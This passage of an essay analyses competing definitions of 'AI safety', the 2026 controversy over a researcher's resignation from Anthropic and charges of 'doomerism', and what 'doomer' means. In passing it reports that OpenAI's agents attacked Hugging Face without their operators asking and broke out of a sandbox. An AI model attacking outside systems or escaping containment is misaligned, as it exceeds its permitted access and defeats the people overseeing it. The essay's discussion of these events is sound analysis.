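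People who fear catastrophe might worry that their work would get less priority in a broader field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would still come first, but only if it turned out to prevent the most harm, and they suspect that it wouldn't. Their definition therefore doesn't settle the main disagreement about AI risk, but changes a dispute about what belongs in the field into one about what the field should fund.

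If "AI safety" covers only catastrophes, researchers who study biased software can still do the same work under the name of AI ethics. The choice of concept then affects the total amount of harm mainly if work called "AI safety" gets more money and political influence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think it does, which is plausible, but their case depends more on this claim about institutions than on the concept itself.

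### Three projects

Even the Safety Conception leaves out much of the moral argument about AI. If a government office uses an accurate and courteous AI system to decide who receives benefits, someone might still ask who gave the office the right to let a machine decide. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place such questions of legitimacy outside AI safety because these aren't naturally about reducing harm. They also exclude justice for people AI has already harmed, and work on the good AI could do, such as new forms of political representation. Explaining a decision to the person it affects also falls outside AI safety if the explanation is valuable only for its own sake.

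Under the Safety Conception, whether an audit for bias counts as AI safety depends on its aim. Suppose auditors find that a hiring tool shortlists 30 in every 100 men but only 18 in every 100 equally qualified women. If they want the developer to fix the tool, the audit is AI safety. If they only want to establish which women deserve compensation, it is a matter of justice instead, even if they use the same data. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the audit is not AI safety in either case.

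Governments have sometimes used the broad meaning. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights put independent audits and efforts against discrimination under the principle of "Safe and Effective Systems". In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, however, Fearnley and Habli (2025) list biased hiring tools among the things that "safety" has only recently come to include.

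A study of deceptive behaviour in models is an easier case. If the researchers want to stop models from deceiving people, the study is AI safety under the Safety Conception, whether the victim is one customer or all of humanity. For it to count under the Catastrophic Conception, they would also have to connect it with future systems. If they only wanted to make a model better at bluffing in poker, the study wouldn't be AI safety under either conception.

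Studying deception also has more in common with the hiring audit than the usual division between safety and ethics suggests. Good behaviour may not show whether a model is honest, as with the two cashiers, and an auditor who sees only which applicants a tool rejects may be unable to tell how it used their sex. Both the researcher and the auditor may need to examine the model's internal processing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to share such methods, and they recommend that people who study deception draw on work about misinformation.

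A philosophical paper on whose values to build into an AI is the hardest of the three to classify. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite one such paper, by Iason Gabriel, as work that aims to reduce harm but that the Engineering Conception would exclude, so they evidently count it as AI safety. But they also say that AI safety research takes for granted which outcomes are harmful, and that work challenging such assumptions often falls outside the field. A paper on whose values to use may well challenge those assumptions, because people with different values disagree about what counts as harm.

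Suppose the hospital asks its managers, its ward staff and a patients' group to rank three policies for scarce antibiotics: stocking the hospital first (A), sharing equally across the region (B), or sending the drugs to the sickest patients anywhere (C). The managers rank them A, B, C, the staff B, C, A, and the patients C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so every policy loses to another and majority voting doesn't produce a winner. A philosopher who asks which policy would hurt the fewest people is doing AI safety in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's sense, while one who asks who is entitled to break the deadlock is writing about legitimacy.

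A single paper could do both, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow work to belong to several fields. Still, whose values to use is a central question in value alignment, and their definition covers only part of it. *Safe AI and moral AI* also separates the two ideas, treating safety, meaning not unduly harming people, as conceptually independent of moral alignment.

### Losing extinction in a crowd

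Some people who work on existential risk think that using "AI safety" broadly makes the problem they care about harder to see, so some of them adopted the term "existential safety". *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, an essay that grew out of the work on ARCHES, calls it a mistake to treat "existential safety", "AI safety" and "alignment" as near-synonyms, at least when choosing technical work to prevent an existential catastrophe.

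In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024), Yudkowsky said that most people who work on AI bias had been very scornful of extinction risk. He guessed that they were trying to broaden any word used for efforts against extinction "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". That motive doesn't fit Kirk-Giannini, at least, who has co-written a survey of arguments that AI poses a catastrophic risk. But a broad term could undermine efforts against extinction even if nobody intended it to, because a government could announce a large AI safety budget and spend none of it on preventing extinction.

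Using "AI safety" broadly can also link concern about extinction to unrelated political disputes. After Google's Gemini drew America's founding fathers as Black, Semafor reported that some advocates of AI safety worried the resulting mockery would hurt their whole movement. Krueger complains in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that the Trump administration and technology interests have conflated AI safety with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment and killer robots as well as extinction. He thinks this was easier because early safety work on language models targeted racial and gender bias. Even so, he doesn't think the confusing uses of "AI safety" have done too much damage to the debate.

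People with this worry have tried narrower names. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers research into how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and what research would make one less likely. A post that MIRI (2023) published used the less solemn "AI notkilleveryoneism", with "alignment" in brackets to explain it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say their arguments apply to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. But work on existential risk can have its own name without becoming a separate discipline. Cardiology has its own name, journals and conferences, and is still part of medicine. "Existential safety" could likewise name one branch of a broad field, and the term would let people say how much of an AI safety budget goes to preventing extinction.

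Narrower terms can still be unclear. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that people on both sides of the debate use terms loosely. In one book, Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on extinction, discusses lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly separating them. Yoshua Bengio, who takes extinction seriously, seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms.

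People who don't work on extinction risk also complain that the word "safety" has grown too broad. After the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas said its declaration had stretched the word to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli quote him alongside the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compared broadening the term to asking America's workplace safety agency to handle discrimination and retain laid-off workers too.

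Fearnley and Habli start from what safety engineers mean by "safety", which in matters of health mostly covers physical injury and severe psychological damage. They argue that the word has since expanded to cover systemic injustice, milder effects on mental wellbeing, and existential risk. They therefore treat extinction, like bias, as a recent addition to its meaning, which seems odd because killing everybody is clearly harm to human health. Their better reason is that existential risk also includes people losing control over their future, which could happen without anyone being injured.

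They don't say whether the expansion is good overall. It could encourage developers to look for more kinds of harm and to state in a safety case which kinds they have considered. But they warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word may stop being useful in practice. They think keeping some distinctions between fields can help people know who is responsible for what. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, don't want AI companies to have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

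### A word with the wrong friends

Some AI ethics researchers object to the term "AI safety" because of the people who have used it. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), they see these people as a small, mostly privileged group that claims to speak for humanity and has won money and influence while playing down ethics researchers' expertise. Some trace the group's concerns to TESCREAL, their acronym for a set of ideologies from transhumanism to longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter morally as much as people now. Many also say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

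A broader definition may not satisfy these critics. In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris said that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and vulnerable communities. This is close to what Harding and Kirk-Giannini want. But in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) noted that many people applauded her mention of current harms even though she had still tied policymaking firmly to "safe AI". If people already associate the word "safety" with one group, an invitation to work on AI safety can sound like a request to join that group.

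Bristow and colleagues suggest a way to keep the word while rejecting the group's ideas. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished the vague concept of justice, which nearly everyone accepts, from particular conceptions of it, which people disagree about. Likewise, someone can accept the general concept of AI safety but reject a conception in which building superhuman AI is humanity's destiny. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint, and the philosopher Seth Lazar took roughly this approach in a 2023 article in Science. They kept the word and argued that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy.

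This argument answers the objection to the ideas better than the objection about money and influence. An ethics researcher can agree with Rawls and still doubt that she will get a fair hearing at an AI safety conference. It is also unclear why the merged field should be called AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's reasons for grouping research by harm would support a field called "AI harm reduction" almost as well, and that name is too new to have caused resentment.

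The common alternatives to "safety" also have problems, according to Bristow and colleagues. They say "short-term" is a poor name for problems like discrimination, which will be around for the foreseeable future, and that it can make the people who study them sound short-sighted. "Long-term" flatters the people who use it, and may be wrong if AI gets out of control within a decade. Krueger similarly complains in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that the old phrase "long-term safety" implied existential risk was far off.

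"Ethics" misleads because concern for future generations is itself an ethical view, and because people often reduce ethics to a short list of faults in models. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that a biased police system doesn't threaten the safety of the people it targets. "Alignment" can be a euphemism, and Bristow and colleagues think it is too mild a word for a system that unfairly damages someone's job prospects or credit score. The word also suggests lining up two straight edges, although people's stated preferences, interests and values may differ from one another. Some people have learned to expect less than would be good for them, so an AI that gave them what they asked for would not serve them well.

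According to Bristow and colleagues, one of the root differences between the two camps is how likely people think it is that AI will escape human control. No choice of label would settle that disagreement. They also stress that many people belong to neither camp. They advise people to say openly when they agree with the other side, and institutions to let different teams handle different concerns.

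### Laptops and aeroplanes

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent teacher of machine learning, wants to replace the term "AI safety" with "responsible AI". In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, a letter written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, he argues that "AI safety" suggests the technology itself can be unsafe, whereas he thinks the danger lies in how people apply it. He still wants to stop harmful uses of AI, such as sexual deepfakes, misinformation, unsafe medical diagnoses and addictive apps. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count work on all of these as AI safety.

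Ng thinks AI is more like a laptop than an aeroplane. People can use a laptop well or badly, but nobody works on "laptop safety", whereas a badly built aeroplane is likely to have an accident even with a skilled and attentive pilot. He hopes the new phrase will remind people of their duty not to build harmful applications and will speed up AI's benefits. In his view, the 2023 summit wasted time on science-fiction fears and slowed AI development in Europe without making anyone safer.

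Khlaaf would agree with part of this, since she holds that a general-purpose model can only be called safe for a particular use. Ng's comparison also gives a useful test, which is whether careful, skilled operators can still have an accident. The incidents of 2026 suggest that some AI systems are closer to the aeroplane. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, their operators were experts at OpenAI who had not asked for the attack. Ng could reply that a model with tools and network access is already an application, and that somebody chose to run it. But if training and testing a model count as applying it, then almost everything that could go wrong with AI falls on the application side of his distinction.

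His distinction also fits poorly with harm caused by developing AI rather than using it. For example, artists have objected that developers trained image generators on their work without consent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include this kind of harm because their definition covers development as well as deployment. "Responsible AI" could include it too, but only if it holds the people who make the technology responsible as well as those who decide how to use it.

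## The view that AI safety is doomerism under another name

Two groups with opposite politics say that "AI safety" is only a respectable name for doomerism. Supporters of faster development say a small network uses talk of safety to control the technology and keep out competitors. Critics of the AI industry say talk of extinction flatters the companies and draws attention away from the harm they already do. Both groups made the charge loudly in September 2026, after a resignation from Anthropic put human extinction on the television news.

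### A resignation, an essay and a "hoax"

On 8 September, a 27-year-old British researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post passed 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

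Coxon made claims about what AI researchers believe, what AI will do, and how responsibly the two companies behave. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who considers the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd, argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that people should judge such claims separately. Coxon had worked at the two companies for about three years, so he could report what his colleagues thought. Marcus considered some of the other claims speculative and some outside Coxon's expertise.

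Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that building AI too fast "is reckless" and proposed three steps, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm*. AI companies would give outside evaluators the sort of access employees have, to check safety practices and investigate incidents. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and checks on progress. Governments would try to coordinate. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

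President Trump wrote that AI destroying humanity, "and all other things bad, is a HOAX", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). Taken literally, "all other things bad" includes fraud and discrimination. In the same posts, he boasted that his administration had stopped AI companies from doing bad things and had "tremendous" power over them. The Defense Department promised "Americanism, not effective altruism" in a graphic it posted. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and many of its members consider AI a grave danger.

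CNN took the headline "OK, 'doomer'" from a Trump official's answer to a question about whether AI will end humanity. The phrase plays on "OK boomer", which young people use to dismiss their elders. Sugata AI's *AI and the end of humanity?* keeps the headline but appears to be a machine-written version of the story. It describes the official as a doomer, when the official was mocking one.

Officials were less dismissive in private. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had called the reaction to Coxon a "doom loop". The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* reported that on 15 September, the day after Trump's posts, Michael and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke to an Anthropic executive about AI safety risks.

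### Control of the technology

In October 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity (Axios, *New AI battle*, 2025). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them to its own advantage. The next month, Sacks blamed the public's distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, 2025).

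Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another Silicon Valley figure, were key architects of the administration's AI agenda, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Sacks gave up his post in May 2026 but still co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers.

Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the AI safety movement, makes a fuller case. Its writer divides doomers into believers around San Francisco, who want AI development halted, and companies such as Anthropic, which say the danger is manageable under their own control. The writer concedes that most of them are sincere, but argues that both camps want the same small circle in charge. The writer says "safety" suits them because it is "an exceptionally elastic label", which can cover preventing real harm but also deciding which opinions a model may express. Social media companies, the writer says, stretched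 the word in the same way when they went from fighting misinformation to censorship.

Dossier has also applied this argument to Amodei's plan, saying that smaller companies could not afford to comply and that the outside evaluators would come from the same circle as the companies they checked. Vice President JD Vance also suggested that the largest companies' requests for regulation might be a "Trojan horse".

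Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), and others looked for the network behind it. *Follow the Power*, by amuse on X, begins its evidence with the Wall Street Journal's story, which appeared about 18 minutes before Coxon posted, so somebody must have briefed the paper. People from three AI policy groups, including Encode AI and the AI Futures Project, shared the post within 15 minutes. A fund associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn had recommended $516,000 for Encode and more than $2 million for AI Futures in 2025. Tallinn also led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. The writer admits that no document shows him directing anyone's post.

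The news site Pirate Wires later reported that a communications firm had helped Coxon get interviews, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Coxon had told Fox News that he hadn't worked with any third parties. In another interview, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he said he had decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. If Pirate Wires is right, his answer to Fox was at least incomplete. But Pirate Wires didn't dispute his claims about AI, and the firm's clients have included both Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who has criticised the focus on extinction.

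Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI, made the charge more generously in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He called Coxon a long-standing doomer whose allies know how to manipulate the media, but thought Coxon's fear was sincere.

Other critics attacked the network's beliefs. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, called effective altruism a "doomsday cult" that had predicted the end of humanity since the early 2000s, with "no rooting in a technical reality". A Trump political adviser claimed in a memo that effective altruists had "built the AI-doom pipeline". The memo circulated in the White House, and Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for *Scoop*. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families" because some of them worry about animal suffering, and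 named Amodei as one of the people who built their network. Amodei has denied being a member.

### A convenient story

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of existential risk is "highly convenient" for tech executives whether or not they believe it, because it lets them avoid confronting harms that everyone already knows about. She also finds the timing suspicious, because the executives began talking about a danger beyond anyone's comprehension when people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and some schools were banning AI from classrooms.

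In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (2026), Kat Tenbarge, a journalist who covers internet culture, calls apocalyptic announcements a tried-and-true way for the industry to build market hype and influence regulation. She contrasts them with pollution from AI data centres, disinformation, and software that makes fake nude pictures of real people. The technology writer Karl Bode argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) that the press is so preoccupied with doomsday that it overlooks a deadlier problem, the failure of America's public-interest regulators.

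The science writer Philip Ball objects to people treating the industry as an authority. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complains that journalists who reported Coxon's and Hubinger's forecasts rarely asked where they came from, and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Ball thinks Silicon Valley has encouraged this with a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. A warning that the inventions might kill everybody adds to the myth. He also says the industry presents technical progress as almost a law of nature, which makes it harder to suggest not building the technology.

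This is a good argument about expertise. Knowing a lot about how language models behave doesn't by itself qualify someone who trains them to estimate how a virus would spread or how a government would respond to an attack on its power grid. The argument works less well against Geoffrey Hinton, whom Ball also discusses. Hinton is no epidemiologist either, but he is hard to treat as a voice of the industry because he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI.

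### Five targets

These writers often sound as if they are attacking the same thing, but a reply that answered one of them would leave another untouched.

| Text | Main target | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Sankar's interview | The prediction of extinction | Evidence on whether AI could kill everyone |
| The White House memo, reported by Curi and Caputo | Effective altruism, and Anthropic through its founders' ties to it | Evidence about what Anthropic does |
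| Dossier on Amodei's essay | A policy, and the motive behind it | Rules that small companies can afford, with independent evaluators |
| Lennard | Executives' use of public attention | Action on present harms |
| Ball | The industry's authority to frame the debate | Scrutiny by people from outside the industry |

People go wrong when they treat an argument against one claim as an argument against another. Even if Sankar is right that extinction is a fantasy, there is still reason to test whether a model can break out of a sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Likewise, a person who cares too much about shrimp can still be right about a security flaw.

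Researchers can lose jobs over this mistake. When the American government was setting up its AI Safety Institute, staff at the parent agency reportedly rebelled against the planned appointment of Paul Christiano. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described him as a leading doomer who predicted a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity. He had also helped invent a method that companies use to train chatbots from people's feedback. His forecast might have been a reason to ask whether he would choose the right things to test, but not to doubt the results, as long as other people could repeat the tests. He later became head of safety at the institute's successor.

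Dossier's complaint about elastic labels is better because it is about conflation. The remedy is for anyone who says "safety" to specify the harm and the measure they have in mind. But the writer also stretches the word "alignment" by describing it as a system for deciding which values AI models may have. This is a fair worry about value alignment, since somebody has to choose the values. It has little to do with intent alignment, which in the hospital example means checking whether the ordering agent is trying to buy what the pharmacists asked for.

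Some critics of doomerism distinguish it from concern about AI safety. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) endorses Sankar's attack but accepts that fraud, deepfakes, biased outputs and weak cybersecurity are real problems. Tenbarge and Lennard say the extinction debate hides some of these harms. In PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026), another conservative writer calls the word "hoax" unhelpful and recalls the Mississippi steamboats. People could support steamboat safety rules without believing that the boats threatened human survival. Nearly 4,000 people died on the river system between 1810 and 1840, largely because boilers burst or boats caught fire, and a law of 1852 helped to reduce the accidents.

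### Rules that suit the biggest companies

Distinguishing these terms weakens the argument about market concentration the least, because that argument holds even if AI is as dangerous as Amodei says and he believes everything in his essay.

Suppose a law required every AI developer to host a team of evaluators and keep detailed records, at a cost of $20 million a year. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The law might improve safety and still leave the large company with fewer competitors. An agreement between the leading companies to slow down has a similar problem, because rivals who jointly limit their output can keep prices high whatever their reasons for agreeing.

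Legislators can reduce the burden by exempting small developers or by applying the rules only to the most capable models. They can also choose the evaluators themselves and include people who think extinction is unlikely. These are ordinary questions of regulatory design, and the answers don't depend on whether anyone is a doomer. Dossier rightly raises them but overstates the case by treating the cost to competitors as proof of what Amodei wants.

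The companies' own record is mixed. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* (2026) cites an industry source who said the leading companies were working with lawmakers on possible regulation, as one would expect if they hoped to shape the rules. But it also notes that American AI companies had argued against regulation, saying it would hinder them in the race with China. In a 2025 interview described by Fortune (2025), Amodei angrily denied that he wants to control the industry, and he was just as angry at being labelled a doomer. His denial is weak evidence, since he would presumably deny it either way.

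Sacks's own position shows that the charge of doomerism has little to do with safety work. He told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that developers must make their products safe or "step aside for people who can do that", and that they shouldn't build the technology if they couldn't control it. He also said he would support a company that slowed down because its unreleased models frightened it. He opposes an industry-wide pause and government intervention to make AI safe. But a developer can only follow his advice by testing and containing its models, and AI safety researchers do much of that work.

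His remedy also leaves each company to judge its own products. Khlaaf and Myers West, who are critics of the industry, object to this, and Dossier raises a related concern about evaluators who share the companies' outlook. Both critiques favor a more independent check than the companies have so far accepted, although Dossier would probably not want the government to provide it.

### Who gains from fear

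Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, favours faster development but shares the critics' suspicion of hype. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked at a conference two days after Coxon's post, according to Townhall's *Jensen Huang Calls AI Doom 'Complete Nonsense'* (2026). Serazio (2026) likewise argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that such warnings help sell AI, because a machine that could destroy the world must be extraordinarily powerful. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* adds two more possible motives: Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and both would welcome a slowdown while they struggled to finance and build data centres.

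There is also evidence that fear was bad for business. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the panic. OpenAI postponed its share sale until 2027, citing safety. Sacks wanted the authorities to halt Anthropic's share sale until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims, and Curi and Caputo thought the political attacks on Amodei would worry investors. In the week of Coxon's post, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the AI companies were in "full panic" because they thought the public disliked AI. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reported that Huang himself had said in July that scaring people away from AI was the greater danger. Fear can't easily be both the best advertisement for AI and the main threat to its sales, though it could impress investors while putting off ordinary users.

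Coxon said he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. His critics replied that he had other motives. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a donor to AI safety groups who had also invested in Anthropic. Its writer concedes that none of this necessarily disproves what Coxon said.

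What a speaker stands to lose does matter in judging whether he is sincere. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker believes his own warning. An executive about to sell shares might give the warning 90% of the time if he believed it and 60% of the time if he didn't. Hearing the warning should then raise the listener's estimate only to 60%. Now suppose that 20% of speakers who believed the warning would give up valuable shares to deliver it, but only 2% of those who didn't believe it would. Seeing a speaker do so should raise the estimate from 50% to about 91%. The numbers are invented, but they show why critics spent so much effort on Coxon's finances and career.

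Being sincere doesn't make him right, so neither side can prove much by arguing about motives. Sankar's argument depends on the doomers being sincere, since people in a cult believe what they preach. If they have held these beliefs since the early 2000s, before there was anything to sell, the beliefs did not begin as a sales pitch, though companies may use them as one now. Arguing from motives could also discredit the critics, because Nvidia profits when companies build more data centres and Sacks has invested in technology companies. According to Gizmodo, Coxon told Time that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane" because anybody could look up what the chief executives had said in public.

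### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Lennard's argument is about attention, so it could hold even if everyone is sincere. Newspapers have limited space, and legislatures have limited time for hearings. The political response in September gives her some support. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with Democrats on a bill about AI's most catastrophic risks, such as its use in making biological weapons, but the bill would do nothing for people who live beside a data centre.

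But attention to AI can also grow. Many people who noticed Coxon's post had never followed any debate about AI, and some may have gone on to learn about AI's other harms. GZERO's commentary dismissed extinction, then warned about hackers and about China's use of AI to spy on Uyghurs. It would take experiments to find out whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms, because the timing of a few speeches isn't enough evidence.

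Equating AI safety with doomerism also harms the critics' own cause. If "AI safety" just means doomerism, a politician who dismisses the doomers can feel that he has dealt with safety. With the phrase "all other things bad", Trump dismisses Tenbarge's concern about fake nudes and Lennard's about data centres along with extinction. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, critics of the industry could call their own work AI safety and accuse the companies of neglecting it.

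### Apocalyptic language and violence

Another objection to doomerism is that it may get people killed. Jordyn Abrams argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026) that people who expect the end of the world will tolerate more extreme actions to prevent it. In April 2026, a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. The suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had earlier told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams says he had a manifesto with a list of AI executives to kill. She also discusses the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. Abrams adds that the leader came from the wider rationalist community but did not represent it.

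Abrams compares these cases with the Islamic State and with white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse. The comparison makes her mechanism plausible, because those movements also persuaded followers that ordinary moral rules no longer applied. It is much weaker evidence that executives' warnings about AI cause violence. Moreno-Gama's statements show what he believed, but not where he got the belief or whether calmer language would have stopped him. Ted Kaczynski, whom Abrams also cites, began mailing bombs in the 1970s, decades before AI executives issued such warnings.

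Looking only at people who became violent also hides how rare they are. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is around 100 million adults, almost none of whom attack anybody, so apocalyptic belief is a very poor predictor of violence. Apocalyptic messages could still cause violence, but too rarely for an opinion survey to detect. A message that reached 100 million people and moved one in 50 million of them to violence would produce two attackers.

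The speakers Abrams criticises include people on several sides of the debate. Gizmodo recalled that Altman, the target of the attack, had signed a letter about the "risk of extinction" and warned that AI could help people design new pathogens. Abrams also mentions the investor Peter Thiel, who warned of an antichrist who opposes technology in apocalyptic lectures in San Francisco.

Abrams says companies must be open about the risks. Her advice is about tone, and a developer could follow it and still publish every test result and serious forecast. Dossier's writer goes much further, alleging that "plenty of AI Doomers" have advocated terrorist-like behaviour, but gives no example. Even if some have, the right response is to condemn them and for the police to take threats seriously, not to give up safety testing.

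## How many different beliefs the word doomer covers

Critics call people doomers for at least five different beliefs. One is that AI could kill everyone or do comparable damage. The others are that it probably will, that this will happen soon, that nobody can prevent it, and that people should stop developing AI.

None of these beliefs implies the next. An asteroid could wipe out humanity this century, but astronomers think it very unlikely. Someone can think an AI catastrophe probable but not expect it before 2100. A danger can be close and still preventable, as when a surgeon removes an inflamed appendix. And anyone who thinks nothing can be done has no reason to want a halt, because everyone would die anyway.

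Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional claim about superintelligence, so a reader who thinks nobody will build it could accept the claim and still expect to survive.

Even very pessimistic people are seldom fatalists. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* doubted that researchers would solve the technical problems of alignment even with 100 years of work, and concluded that increasing human intelligence had become much more important.

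### Five per cent and thirty per cent

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone and wants governments to halt its development. Ben thinks the chance is 30% and works for a company that builds AI.

Let G be what the world gains if AI goes well and L what it loses if everyone dies. For Anna, going ahead is worth 0.95G − 0.05L, which is negative if L is more than 19 times G. She thinks L is far larger than that, because people can rebuild after other disasters but not after extinction. Governments could also lift a halt later, so it might only delay G.

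Ben thinks somebody will build the technology whatever he does. He puts the risk that it kills everybody at 20% if a careful company gets there first and 40% if a careless one does. He believes a careful company has a 50% chance of being first if his own takes part, but only a 20% chance if it doesn't. The total risk is then 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30% with his company and 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 40% = 36% without it, so Ben thinks he is making the world safer by building the technology.

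Ben could adopt Anna's policy without becoming more afraid of AI. Suppose his company stopped building AI and campaigned for a halt, and a successful halt would remove the risk. If the campaign had a chance *s* of success, the risk would be 36% × (1 − *s*), which is below 30% when *s* is more than one in six. Ben may also have overlooked his effect on other companies. If competition from his company makes its rivals hurry, and this adds six percentage points to the risk, it cancels the reduction he expected from building AI himself.

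If "doomer" means someone who thinks extinction is likely, Ben is closer to being one, though even he thinks people will probably survive. If it means someone who wants to stop AI, Anna is one. If it covers everyone who takes the possibility of extinction seriously, both are doomers, and a politician who hears the word won't know which of them would support a ban.

### People who hold some of the beliefs

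Some people in the industry are in a position like Ben's, including Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, with his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* quotes him and complains that people who make such predictions nearly always go on building AI. Its writer argues that these people want the public to accept AI development as inevitable and discuss only how to do it, and that they don't want anyone to halt or slow it.

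This is less true of Hubinger's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who rejects the label "doomer". He called for slower development in September 2026 but has kept his company building AI. Ball reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who no longer works in the industry, told the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

Someone can give a high estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe and still be optimistic about alignment research. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, which he said lacked binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, Shapira reports that Turner also thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected.

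Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is joining Harvard as a professor of public policy, wants a pause without expecting extinction. According to Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Casper is relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence killing everyone. He worries that a handful of companies will control extremely powerful AI and leave the public weak and dependent. He would also like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. That makes sense if the creators are those companies, since such alignment would give them more control. Someone who defined doomers by the policies they support might count him as one, but many of the people usually called doomers work on the research he wants to stop.

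Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, accepts only that extinction is possible. When Mounk asked him about it after the attack on Hugging Face, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he said he couldn't categorically rule it out but compared it to aliens landing tomorrow. He has also argued that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, so his view doesn't depend on AI being weak.

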